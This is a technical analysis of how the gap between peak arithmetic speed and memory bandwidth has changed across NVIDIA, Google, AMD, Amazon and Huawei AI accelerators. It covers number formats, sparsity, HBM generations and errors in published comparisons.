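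In Google's lower-cost TPU line, peak FLOP/s increased 4.7-fold from the v5e to the v6e while memory bandwidth only doubled, so the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth rose 2.3-fold. Two chips released about a year apart are too few to estimate a growth rate.

### The eighth generation

Google announced two eighth-generation chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for running models. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon" in mid-November, along with two later additions, so Ironwood remains the newest TPU that customers can use. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give peak speeds for the 8t and 8i only in FP4, a 4-bit format:

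| TPU | FP4 PFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | FP4 FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4.6 | 7.38 | 625 |
| 8t | 12.6 | 6.53 | 1,930 |
| 8i | 10.1 | 8.60 | 1,174 |

According to xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*, Ironwood has no dedicated FP4 hardware and runs FP4 work at its FP8 speed, so part of the jump in peak FLOP/s comes from the move to FP4.

The 8t has 11.5% less bandwidth than Ironwood. Its smaller number of HBM stacks explains this better than slower memory chosen to reduce costs, the reason given in Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The 8t has six stacks and the 8i has eight, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That gives about 1.1 TB/s per stack on both chips, compared with 0.92 on Ironwood, so each of the 8t's stacks is faster than Ironwood's.

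The 8i has more bandwidth for its arithmetic than the 8t in FP4, as Google says, but may not in larger formats. Heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) gives 11.6 exaFLOP/s in FP8 for a group of 1,152 8i chips, or 10.1 PFLOP/s each, which suggests that the 8i runs FP8 as fast as FP4. On the 8t, FP4 doubles the speed of the tensor cores. If BF16 runs at half the FP8 speed on both chips, as on Ironwood, the BF16 balance would be about 480 on the 8t and 590 on the 8i.

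These are estimates, and the 8t can't go in the BF16 series until Google publishes its BF16 speed. A balance of 480 FLOP per byte would mean growth of about 25% a year since v2, so the gap between peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth would have kept widening for TPUs in the year when it narrowed for NVIDIA.

### AMD, Amazon and Huawei

The next table uses the makers' own dense 16-bit figures.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | FLOP per byte |
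|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 185 | 1.23 | 150 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 383 | 3.28 | 117 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 5.3 | 247 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 1,307 | 6.0 | 218 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,517 | 8.0 | 315 |
| AWS Trainium | 2022 | 190 | 0.82 | 232 |
| AWS Trainium2 | 2024 | 667 | 2.9 | 230 |
| AWS Trainium3 | 2025 | 671 | 4.9 | 137 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 | 1.2 | 213 |
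| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 752 | 3.2 | 235 |

From the MI100 to the MI355X, AMD's 16-bit speed grew 2.8-fold every two years (69% a year), its bandwidth 2.1-fold (45%) and its balance, the ratio of speed to bandwidth, 1.3-fold (16%). Over the same years, NVIDIA's balance grew by 7% or 13% a year, depending on which version of the A100 is the starting point. AMD's rate also depends on the starting point, because the MI100 runs BF16 at only half its FP16 speed. Starting from its BF16 peak would raise the growth in balance from 16% to 33% a year.

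AMD's accelerators started behind NVIDIA's but improved faster. This agrees with *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, in which Del Sozzo and colleagues compared top GPUs and found that NVIDIA's performance lead was narrowing.

Bandwidths are similar because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and every large chipmaker outside China buys from them. The B300, the MI355X and Ironwood each have eight stacks of HBM3E, with bandwidths of 8.0, 8.0 and 7.4 TB/s.

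Chipmakers can still choose how many memory stacks to use. AMD gave the MI300X eight stacks when the H100 had five, so the MI300X had a lower ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth despite its faster arithmetic. With HBM4, AMD announced 19.6 TB/s for the MI455X, almost the same as Rubin's 19.2 TB/s, but planned to use twelve stacks with slower pins than Rubin's eight.

With Trainium3, Amazon left 16-bit speed almost unchanged from Trainium2 but raised memory bandwidth by 69%, so the 16-bit balance fell to 137. Amazon put the added arithmetic into 8-bit formats, a choice similar to the one NVIDIA made with Rubin. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) gives Trainium3's FP8 speed as about 2.5 PFLOP/s, almost double Trainium2's 1.3. The FP8 balance therefore rose from about 450 to 510.

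The ratio of peak FLOP/s to memory bandwidth in Huawei's accelerators has barely changed in six years. The 910C joins two dies of the previous model in one package, and each die keeps its own memory, so speed and bandwidth doubled together. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to foreign HBM, and in 2025 it announced its own memory for the next chip, the Ascend 950. It planned two versions, both with a peak FP8 speed of 1 PFLOP/s. One would have 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth and the other 4 TB/s, or 625 and 250 FLOP per byte. A dataset that recorded only the name "Ascend 950" could therefore have the bandwidth wrong by a factor of 2.5.

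### Chips that keep their data in SRAM

Some chips avoid DRAM for most of their work by storing the model's weights in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units. Keeping data on the chip saves energy as well as time. According to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, fetching a 64-bit number from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, whereas an arithmetic operation takes only a few. Those figures are for an older manufacturing process.

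The best-known SRAM chips come from Groq and from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. The table compares figures from Ali and colleagues with those for the H100's HBM. The last column is memory capacity divided by bandwidth.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth, TB/s | 16-bit TFLOP/s | FLOP per byte | Time to read all memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq LPU v1 | 230 MB SRAM | 80 | 188 | 2.4 | 2.9 microseconds |
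| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | 125,000 (sparse) | 6 | 2.1 microseconds |
| H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 | 989 | 295 | 24 milliseconds |

The Groq and Cerebras chips have a machine balance 50 to 120 times lower than the H100's, but their bandwidth figures measure a different quantity, the combined speed of many small memories, each next to its own arithmetic units. Each of the WSE-3's cores, of which there are about 900,000, has about 49 KB of memory and reads it at 23 GB/s. A core that needs data from elsewhere has to get it over the wafer's internal network.

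GPUs also have on-chip memory, but datasheets don't count it in memory bandwidth. The H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors can each read 128 bytes per cycle from their local memory, or about 31 TB/s in total. At that bandwidth, the H100's balance is 32 FLOP per byte instead of 295. The 32 is the right figure to compare with Groq's 2.4, and it is much closer to it than 295 is.

SRAM also holds far less than HBM. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB in FP8, which fits on one H100 but needs more than 300 of Groq's first chips or two of Cerebras's wafers. More advanced manufacturing hasn't helped much, because SRAM has shrunk more slowly than arithmetic circuits. The main on-chip memory of Google's TPUs only quadrupled from v2 to Ironwood, while BF16 speed grew 50-fold.

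Bandwidth ratios can be a misleading guide to measured speed. One Groq chip has 24 times the H100's bandwidth, but Ali and colleagues list 284 tokens per second per user for Llama 3 70B on Groq's first chips, compared with roughly 30 to 200 for GPU services running models of that size. GPU services can also respond faster to each user by serving fewer users at once, so the comparison doesn't reflect hardware alone.

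Makers now combine chips that have attached DRAM with chips that rely on SRAM. NVIDIA licensed Groq's design and sells it as a companion to Rubin for generating text, while Amazon processes prompts on Trainium3 and generates text on Cerebras's chips. Chips without attached DRAM have no machine balance as defined here, and including their SRAM bandwidth in a trend would make the gap between peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth appear to close suddenly.

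### Whether the gap is mainly NVIDIA's

| 16-bit arithmetic | FLOP/s, per two years | Bandwidth | Machine balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, V100 to B300, 2017–2025 | 2.1 (44% a year) | 1.7 (31%) | 1.19 (9%) |
| Google, v2 to Ironwood, 2017–2025 | 2.7 (63%) | 1.8 (34%) | 1.48 (22%) |
| AMD, MI100 to MI355X, 2020–2025 | 2.8 (69%) | 2.1 (45%) | 1.34 (16%) |
| AWS, Trainium to Trainium3, 2022–2025 | 2.3 (52%) | 3.3 (81%) | 0.70 (−16%) |

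Up to 2025, balance rose at NVIDIA, Google and AMD, the three makers with the longest records, and it rose most slowly at NVIDIA. Google and AMD started with a lower balance than NVIDIA's chips had at the time, so part of their faster growth was catching up. Even Google's rate is below the 1.8- to 1.9-fold growth every two years in the MIT and twenty-year estimates.

The jump in 2016 and 2017, which accounts for about half of the growth in the MIT estimate, is specific to NVIDIA. Google's training chips had tensor cores from the start, so their trend has no such jump.

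Since 2025, the ratio of peak 16-bit FLOP/s to memory bandwidth has fallen with Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin, but it will probably rise with Google's eighth-generation TPUs. The makers all buy similar memory, so the difference comes from how many memory stacks they attach and how much of the chip they devote to 16-bit arithmetic.

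## How much of the gap comes from smaller number formats

Mixing number formats can make NVIDIA's chips appear to improve much faster than any of the estimates above suggest. The best-known example is Huang's law. In the version NVIDIA presented in 2024, its GPUs went from 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 on the P100 (2016) to 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4 on the B200 (2024), according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. That is a thousandfold increase in eight years, or 5.7-fold every two years (138% a year).

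Memory bandwidth grew only 11-fold over the same period, from 0.73 to 8 TB/s. Dividing the two speeds by these bandwidths gives 26 FLOP per byte for the P100 and 2,500 for the B200, so the gap appears to have widened almost 100-fold. But a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so the chip can fetch four times as many per second. Correcting for this and for sparsity leaves a 12-fold rise, and much of that came from the switch to tensor cores in 2017.

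### What goes into Huang's law

Sparsity doubles the quoted speed, so the B200's dense FP4 speed in this comparison is 10,000 TFLOP/s. If each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, the chip reaches a quarter of that, 2,500 TFLOP/s, in 16-bit arithmetic. (This matches the faster Blackwell version in the GB200. The ordinary B200 reaches 2,250.)

| Part of the increase, P100 to B200 | Factor |
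|---|---|
| Format, from 16 to 4 bits | 4 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Everything else | 132 |
| Total | 1,053 |

The 132-fold increase in the third row is 3.4-fold every two years (84% a year), but some of it would be hard to repeat. Tensor cores made the V100 6.6 times as fast as the P100, and Blackwell puts two very large dies in one package where the V100 had one. Excluding these two gains, 16-bit speed grew tenfold in the seven years after the V100. That is 1.9-fold every two years (39% a year), close to Epoch AI's 36% for a single format.

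Dally (2026), NVIDIA's chief scientist, attributes much more of the progress to number formats. His talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, breaks down a 5,000-fold increase over 12 years, from 4 TFLOP/s in FP32 to Blackwell's 20,000 TFLOP/s. He credits number formats with a factor of 32, better manufacturing processes with 3, sparsity with 2 and the second die with 2. That leaves a factor of 13 for complex instructions such as those of the tensor cores. Fetching an instruction and its inputs on a general unit takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times as much energy as the multiply-add itself. One tensor core instruction on the V100 does 64 multiply-adds, which spreads that overhead over far more arithmetic.

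Dally's factor of 32 is based on energy, so it is larger than the factor of 8 that comes from doubling speed with each halving from 32 to 4 bits. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the bits cuts its energy to about a quarter. Peak speed has usually only doubled with each halving, so 8 is the better factor for comparing datasheets. Dally used the same accounting in 2023, when he credited number formats with a factor of 16 in a thousandfold increase and called this the biggest gain (StatNano, 2023; Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*).

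The growth rate in Huang's law also depends on the starting year. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* describes a thousandfold gain in a decade, or about 100% a year. Slides hosted by ACM show a 317-fold gain from the K20X in 2012 to the A100 in 2020, or 105% a year. The 5,000-fold gain in Dally's talk is 103% a year. Growth is much faster in the version that starts in 2016 because it leaves out the four years before the P100, when speed grew only about fivefold, and begins just before tensor cores arrived.

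Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law uses only five GPUs or generations and that mixing formats is "certainly incorrect" for predicting future progress. They think it implausible, for physical and functional reasons, that the number of bits can keep shrinking. The objection is strong because NVIDIA has already gone from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. If each doubled the speed, those two halvings would add a factor of 4 in total. They would also be the hardest to use, since a 4-bit number can already take at most 16 values. Dally says that careful scaling makes NVFP4 about as accurate as 6-bit formats, which makes 4-bit arithmetic more useful but doesn't raise its peak speed.

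### FLOP per value

The fairest way to compare chips that use different formats is to count the numbers a chip can fetch instead of the bytes. Memory bandwidth divided by the bytes per value gives the values fetched per second, and dividing peak FLOP/s by that gives FLOP per value:

FLOP per value = peak FLOP/s ÷ (bandwidth ÷ bytes per value) = machine balance × bytes per value.

*Tearing Down the Memory Wall* (Qureshi, Mailthody and colleagues, 2020) calculates, for two NVIDIA GPUs, how many times a program has to use each value it fetches from memory to keep the chip busy. The P100 can do 10.6 trillion FP32 operations per second but fetch only about 186 billion four-byte values, so a program has to use each value about 57 times. (The 732 GB/s bandwidth listed in the paper gives 183 billion values and 58 uses.) The A100 can do 312 trillion FP16 operations per second and fetch 777 billion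 two-byte values, so a program has to use each value about 400 times.

FLOP per byte rose 14-fold between these two chips, from 14 to 201, but FLOP per value rose only 7-fold. The other factor of 2 comes from the A100's values being half the size.

The P100 has the same FLOP per value in FP32 and FP16, because switching to FP16 doubles both its peak FLOP/s and the number of values it can fetch per second. The 2016 doubling of machine balance in the MIT series therefore disappears when the comparison is per value. The jump to tensor cores a year later remains, because the V100 also used 16-bit values and its FLOP per value was 278.

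FLOP per value also determines the batch size at which arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. A formula in *FASTGRPO* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) implies that this batch size is half the FLOP per value in any format. For the H100, it is about 295 in both BF16 and FP8, although the raw FP8 balance of 591 seems to imply that FP8 needs a batch twice as large.

### From the H100 to Rubin, measured three ways

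Whether the gap widened or narrowed between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026 depends on the number format used to measure peak speed. NVIDIA lists dense Rubin speeds of 35,000 TFLOP/s in NVFP4, 17,500 in FP8 and 4,000 in BF16. The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its fastest format is FP8, at 1,979 TFLOP/s.

| Measure | H100 | Rubin | Change | Per two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
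| Lowest format, FLOP per byte | 591 (FP8) | 1,823 (NVFP4) | 3.1× | 1.76 (33% a year) |
| Lowest format, FLOP per value | 591 (FP8) | 911 (NVFP4) | 1.5× | 1.24 (11%) |
| BF16, FLOP per byte | 295 | 208 | 0.71× | 0.84 (−8%) |

The first row shows the largest increase because it compares one-byte values with half-byte values. That difference accounts for a factor of two in the 3.1-fold rise and requires no extra memory bandwidth.

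The second row slightly understates the increase. NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor with every block of 16 values, which adds half a bit to each value. At 4.5 bits per value, Rubin's figure is 1,025 instead of 911, and the increase is 1.7-fold.

The change is almost the same for developers who stay with FP8. Rubin's NVFP4 speed is exactly twice its FP8 speed, so its balance in FP8 is also 911, up from 591 on the H100. The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth widened by about half for 8-bit work, while it narrowed by 29% for 16-bit work.

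The three measures also differ widely over a longer period. From the V100 in 2017 to Rubin, FLOP per byte in the lowest format rose 13-fold, from 139 to 1,823. This can be split into three factors:

| Part of the increase, V100 to Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|
| Growth of the 16-bit balance | 1.5 |
| A quarter as many bytes per value | 4 |
| Extra speed in small formats | 2.2 |
| Total | 13 |

The factor of 4 makes up more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't change how many times a program must use each value. The factor of 2.2 raises that number, because Rubin is 8.75 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16 rather than four times.

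The lowest-format balance rose 1.8-fold every two years (33% a year), FLOP per value rose 1.3-fold (14%), and the 16-bit balance rose 1.09-fold (5%). All three rates come from the same two chips, yet the first is close to the MIT estimate and the second is close to Epoch AI's. The match with the MIT estimate is partly a coincidence, because the MIT series includes no 8-bit or 4-bit speeds and much of its growth comes from the introduction of tensor cores.

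### Halving the bits does not always double the speed

Until recently, each step down to a smaller number format doubled the speed of NVIDIA's tensor cores. The table shows dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. The A100's figures come from the slides hosted by ACM, and its 8-bit and 4-bit figures are for the integer formats INT8 and INT4.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Gain from 16 to 8 bits | Gain from 8 to 4 bits |
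|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 2.0× | – |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 | 2.0× | 3.1× |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4× | 2.0× |

The two exceptions come from NVIDIA's decisions about where to add arithmetic units. NVIDIA raised only the 4-bit speed on the B300, and Rubin's wider tensor cores speed up only the two smaller number formats.

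If a chip's peak FLOP/s doubles each time the number format is halved, its ratio of FLOPs to values fetched from memory is the same in every format, because the number of values fetched per second also doubles. The A100's ratio is 401 in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's is 563 in 16-bit and 8-bit but 875 in 4-bit, and Rubin's is 417 in 16-bit but 911 in 8-bit and 4-bit. A ratio for a chip like the B300 or Rubin is therefore incomplete without its format.

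This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from 16-bit trends to smaller formats, as Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest doing, although they mention the B300 as an exception. For Rubin, doubling the BF16 speed twice gives 16,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, less than half the real figure. Halving the 4-bit speed twice gives 8,750 TFLOP/s in BF16, more than twice the real figure.

Growth rates also depend on the number format. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit speed but more slowly than FP8 speed, which rose 3.0-fold every two years (72% a year). Someone who used the 16-bit trend to forecast 8-bit work would conclude that bandwidth was catching up with arithmetic speed, when it was falling further behind.

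### When stored data are wider than the arithmetic format

FLOP per value assumes that numbers are stored in memory in the same format in which the chip multiplies them. If they are stored in a larger format, the raw balance better shows how the problem has changed. A program that keeps its data in 16 bits and converts it to the chip's fastest format only after fetching it would have to use each value about 1,180 times on the H100 and 3,650 times on Rubin. This is the full 3.1-fold increase from the first row of the comparison, because the bytes per value stay the same.

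Results often take more bits than the inputs. According to Dally, the V100's tensor cores multiply FP16 matrices but add up the products in FP32, because a long sum loses accuracy quickly in a small format. The chip may have to write the final results to DRAM in more bits than the inputs had, though it doesn't have to write every intermediate sum.

In the 8,192-wide matrix multiplication from the roofline example, with 4-bit inputs and a 16-bit result, the two input matrices together take 67 million bytes and the result takes 134 million, leaving out scale factors. The total is half of what the same product needs in BF16, rather than a quarter, because the result is still 16-bit. At Rubin's peak rates, the arithmetic takes 31 microseconds and the memory traffic takes 10. Arithmetic is still the limit, but it takes about 3 times as long as the memory traffic, compared with 9 times for BF16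 on the H100.

The storage needed for a model's weights usually shrinks with the number format. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *FengHuang* that a model with the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would need over 1.34 TB in FP16, and that FP8 cuts this roughly in half. But the chip also has to fetch the KV cache, which holds a language model's intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation and can be in a different format from the weights. With long conversations and large batches, the cache can account for much of the memory traffic.

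The reverse mismatch occurs when some developers store weights in 4 bits to save memory and convert them to BF16 for the arithmetic. On Rubin, that requires 104 operations per stored weight, a quarter of the 417 for weights stored in BF16. To cover all these cases, the formula should use the bytes of the stored data and the FLOP/s of the arithmetic format.

### Sparse figures in dense comparisons

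Mixing sparse and dense figures can cause an error as large as the effect of a change in format. Zhang and colleagues list BF16 speeds and balances for 12 GPU versions, but they give a dense speed of 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 and a sparse speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100. This makes balance appear to rise 3.9-fold in two years, from 153 FLOP per byte on the 80 GB A100 to 591 on the H100. With dense figures for both, it rises 1.9-fold, to 295.

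Zhang and colleagues' table has a different error in its B200 entry. The listed dense speed of 2,250 TFLOP/s and bandwidth of 8 TB/s give a balance of 281 FLOP per byte, but the table reports 562.5, which is the balance for the sparse speed of 4,500 TFLOP/s. These errors don't affect the paper's proposed method for speeding up training, which relies on a batch size measured on the hardware. But the errors make the table a poor source for growth rates and exaggerate the "growing disparity" that the paper describes.

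These mistakes are easy to make because the same number often appears twice on a datasheet. For the H100, 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the sparse BF16 speed and the dense FP8 speed. For the A100, 1,248 trillion operations per second is both the sparse INT8 speed and the dense INT4 speed. The chart with the 317-fold gain uses the A100's 1,248 figure for INT8, so its last chip gets a doubling from sparsity, which none of the earlier chips supported. Without that doubling, the gain is 158-fold, or 3.5-fold every two years (88% a year) instead of 4.2-fold (105% a year).

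Halving a sparse figure no longer always gives the dense one. NVIDIA lists 50,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin in NVFP4 inference, marked as sparse, and 35,000 TFLOP/s in NVFP4 training, marked as dense. Halving the sparse figure would give 25,000 TFLOP/s, which is 29% too low.

### Why two papers find 48% and 64% a year

Two papers from 2026 report different growth rates for the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs, even though both start with the A100 in 2020 and end with a Blackwell chip in 2025. Prasanna finds 48% a year, or 2.2-fold every two years. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) find 64%, or 2.7-fold, in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, a study of whether self-driving cars could run their AI models in remote datacenters.

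The whole difference comes from the speed used for the last chip. Prasanna ends with the B200 at 2,250 TFLOP/s, while Parsa and colleagues end with the B300 and list it at 3,750. The B300's dense 16-bit speed is 2,250, the same as the B200's, and using it would lower their growth rate to 48%.

The 3,750 figure most likely comes from dividing an FP4 speed by four. The fastest version of NVIDIA's B300 generation reaches about 15,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP4, and a quarter of that is 3,750. Dividing by four would have worked for earlier chips, but it doesn't work for the B300 because its 4-bit arithmetic is about three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic.

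Ending with the B200 at its 2024 launch would also give 64%. But the 31% growth rate that Parsa and colleagues report for memory bandwidth fits only the full five years to the B300.

Growth of 64% a year in speed and 31% in bandwidth raises machine balance by 25% a year. Correcting the B300's speed lowers that to 13%, so this one wrong entry nearly doubles the rate at which the gap appears to widen.

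The error also carries over into Parsa and colleagues' forecast, which starts from the B300 and assumes that growth gradually slows. For 2026, their formula gives a 16-bit speed of roughly 6,000 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of a little over 10 TB/s. Rubin has 4,000 TFLOP/s and 19.2 TB/s, so its ratio of speed to bandwidth is about a third of the projected one. The bandwidth error matters more for their conclusions, because they estimate that a large driving model needs 153 milliseconds on a B300 and spends 114 of them reading the weights. If Rubin reached the same share of its peak bandwidth, it would read the weights in about 48 milliseconds.

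### Bit-operations per second

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format also puts different formats on one scale, measured in bit-operations per second. US export controls call this measure Total Processing Performance and base it on dense speeds in whichever format gives the highest score. The October 2022 rules set a threshold of 4,800 trillion bit-operations per second, combined with a limit on the speed of a chip's links to other chips. The A100 was just above the threshold, with a score of 4,992 trillion in each of FP16, INT8 and INT4.

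Dividing a chip's bit-operations per second by its memory bandwidth in bits per second gives exactly its FLOP per value. For the H100, 15,832 trillion bit-operations per second divided by 26.8 trillion bits per second is 591 FLOP per value.

Epoch AI uses bit-operations to compare how much computing power a dollar buys. It estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. This is consistent with a 4-bit speed of 15,000 TFLOP/s for the GB300 and a 16-bit speed of about 19 TFLOP/s for the P100. Without adjusting for bit width, the ratio in FLOP/s would be about 800.

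The measure doesn't remove every effect of format, because chips can still score higher in the formats their makers favour. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the B300 scores 3.54 times as high as the H200, but that comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic for the B300 and 8-bit for the H200. When both chips use BF16 or both use FP8, the ratio is 2.3. Rubin scores 140,000 in NVFP4 and FP8 but 64,000 in BF16.

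Counting bit-operations also treats one 16-bit operation as equal to four 4-bit operations, which is right for memory traffic but little else. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the measure understates the hardware that wide formats need. It also understates the benefit of small formats to a developer whose model works equally well in 4 bits, because the model runs up to four times as fast with no change in bit-operations per second.

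## Where memory bandwidth growth comes from

"DRAM bandwidth" can mean the bandwidth of one memory module, one HBM stack or a whole accelerator package, and their growth rates differ by a factor of three. Bandwidth per HBM stack grew 24% a year from 2013 to 2026. Bandwidth per NVIDIA GPU package grew faster, at 40% a year from the V100 to Rubin, because NVIDIA also attached more stacks and ran them faster relative to the memory standard.

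| What the series follows | Period | Factor per two years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DDR server module | 2003–2020 | 1.3 | 13% |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs with GDDR | 2007–2025 | 1.3 | about 13% |
| One HBM stack | 2013–2026 | 1.5 | 24% |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs with HBM | 2016–2025 | 1.6 | 27% |
| One processor die, V100 to Rubin | 2017–2026 | 1.7 | 30% |
| One GPU package, V100 to Rubin | 2017–2026 | 2.0 | 40% |

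### Six generations of HBM

Ma and Patterson list the highest pin speed and the number of data pins for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Gbit/s per pin | Pins | GB/s per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1.0 | 1,024 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2.4 | 1,024 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 3.6 | 1,024 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 6.4 | 1,024 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 9.8 | 1,024 | 1,254 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

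Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 1.5-fold every two years. A log-linear fit to all six generations gives almost the same rate, 23% a year. Pin speed contributed a factor of 8 (17% a year) and the number of pins a factor of 2.

Up to HBM3E, every gain in bandwidth came from faster pins. HBM4 instead doubled the number of pins, from 1,024 to 2,048. Its listed pin speed is lower than HBM3E's, so with only 1,024 pins it would have had less bandwidth.

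The 8 Gbit/s figure is cautious, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia refutes reports of HBM4 mass production delay*, the HBM4 standard covers 6.4 to over 12 Gbit/s per pin. Using Rubin's pin speed instead would raise the growth rate per stack only from 24% to 25% a year.

### From the V100 to Rubin

NVIDIA gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 TB/s. Spread over the 16,384 data pins of its eight stacks, that is about 9.4 Gbit/s per pin. The same calculation for earlier GPUs shows what changed at each step:

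| GPU | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Pins in total | Gbit/s per pin | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1 | 4 | 4,096 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| A100 40 GB (2020) | 1 | 5 | 5,120 | 2.4 | 1.56 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 5 | 5,120 | 5.2 | 3.35 |
| B200 (2024) | 2 | 8 | 8,192 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 8 | 16,384 | 9.4 | 19.2 |

Memory bandwidth rose 21-fold from the V100 to Rubin. Doubling both the number of stacks and the pins per stack accounts for a factor of 4, and faster pins account for the remaining factor of 5.3.

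In the HBM table, pin speed rose 3.3-fold from HBM2 to HBM4. It grew by a further factor of 1.6 on these GPUs because the V100 ran its pins at about three quarters of HBM2's listed maximum, while Rubin runs them 17% above HBM4's.

Bandwidth growth has also come to depend less on faster pins. From the V100 to the H100, bandwidth rose 3.7-fold, and faster pins accounted for a factor of 3.0. From the H100 to Rubin, it rose 5.7-fold, but faster pins accounted for a factor of only 1.8. The rest came from using eight stacks instead of five and from HBM4's wider connection.

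| | V100 to H100 | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 30% a year | 55% a year |
| Pin speed | 24% a year | 16% a year |
| Number of pins | 5% a year | 34% a year |

Bandwidth growth therefore sped up even though pin speed growth slowed. If only pin speed had improved since the H100, Rubin would have about 6 TB/s of bandwidth, and its 16-bit balance would be around 670 FLOP per byte instead of 208. The recent fall in NVIDIA's 16-bit balance depended on the wider connections, and for bandwidth to keep growing at 55% a year, NVIDIA would have to keep adding pins at a similar pace.

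### Counting processor dies instead of packages

Part of this growth comes from putting more silicon in each package. The B200 and Rubin each join two processor dies, and Rubin's are about as large as chipmakers can print, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Rubin has eight HBM stacks for its two dies, which is the same number per die as the V100 had in 2017, with four stacks for one die.

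Dividing by the number of dies lowers the growth of arithmetic speed and bandwidth equally:

| V100 to Rubin | Per package | Per die |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 32× (47% a year) | 16× (36%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 21× (40%) | 11× (30%) |
| Machine balance | 1.5× (5%) | 1.5× (5%) |

The effect is largest for Blackwell. The B200 has 2.3 times the H100's peak 16-bit FLOP/s and 2.4 times its bandwidth, but each of the B200's two dies has only 14% more FLOP/s and 19% more bandwidth than the H100's single die.

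*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* treats a package with several dies as one GPU. That is reasonable for measuring what a customer gets in one unit, but each additional die is another large piece of silicon to make, power and cool. A forecast based on growth per package assumes that packages will keep getting bigger. NVIDIA's original plan for Rubin Ultra, with four dies and 16 memory stacks, would make the package bigger while keeping four stacks per die.

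Machine balance doesn't depend on this choice, which is a good reason to prefer it when comparing chips with different numbers of dies.

### DDR, GDDR and the switch to HBM

Ordinary server memory has improved much more slowly than HBM. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, has doubled the top speed of DDR with each generation. The bandwidths below are for a module with 64 data pins at the highest speed originally planned for each standard.

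| Standard | Year | Million transfers per second | GB/s per module |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR2 | 2003 | 800 | 6.4 |
| DDR3 | 2007 | 1,600 | 12.8 |
| DDR4 | 2012 | 3,200 | 25.6 |
| DDR5 | 2020 | 6,400 | 51.2 |

That is 13% a year, and the doublings have become less frequent. The first took four years, the second five and the third eight.

Server bandwidth grew faster than this because CPU makers added memory channels, much as NVIDIA added HBM stacks. The EPYC 9755, the recent AMD processor in the earlier CPU comparison, has twelve channels of 48 GB/s each, for a total of 576 GB/s. The Pentium Pro had one channel of 0.52 GB/s. Between the two processors, total bandwidth grew 27% per year, with bandwidth per channel growing about 17% per year and the number of channels about 9%.

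Gholami and colleagues report that DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold in twenty years. At 13% a year, a DDR module's bandwidth would have grown only about 12-fold, so their figure must also include a move to faster types of memory or wider connections.

The MIT data show such a move directly. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit separate trends to GPUs with HBM and GPUs with GDDR, and found that bandwidth grew by 26.8% a year with HBM and about 14 percentage points less with GDDR. The pooled rate is 22.6%, closer to the HBM rate even though more than half of the GPUs use GDDR.

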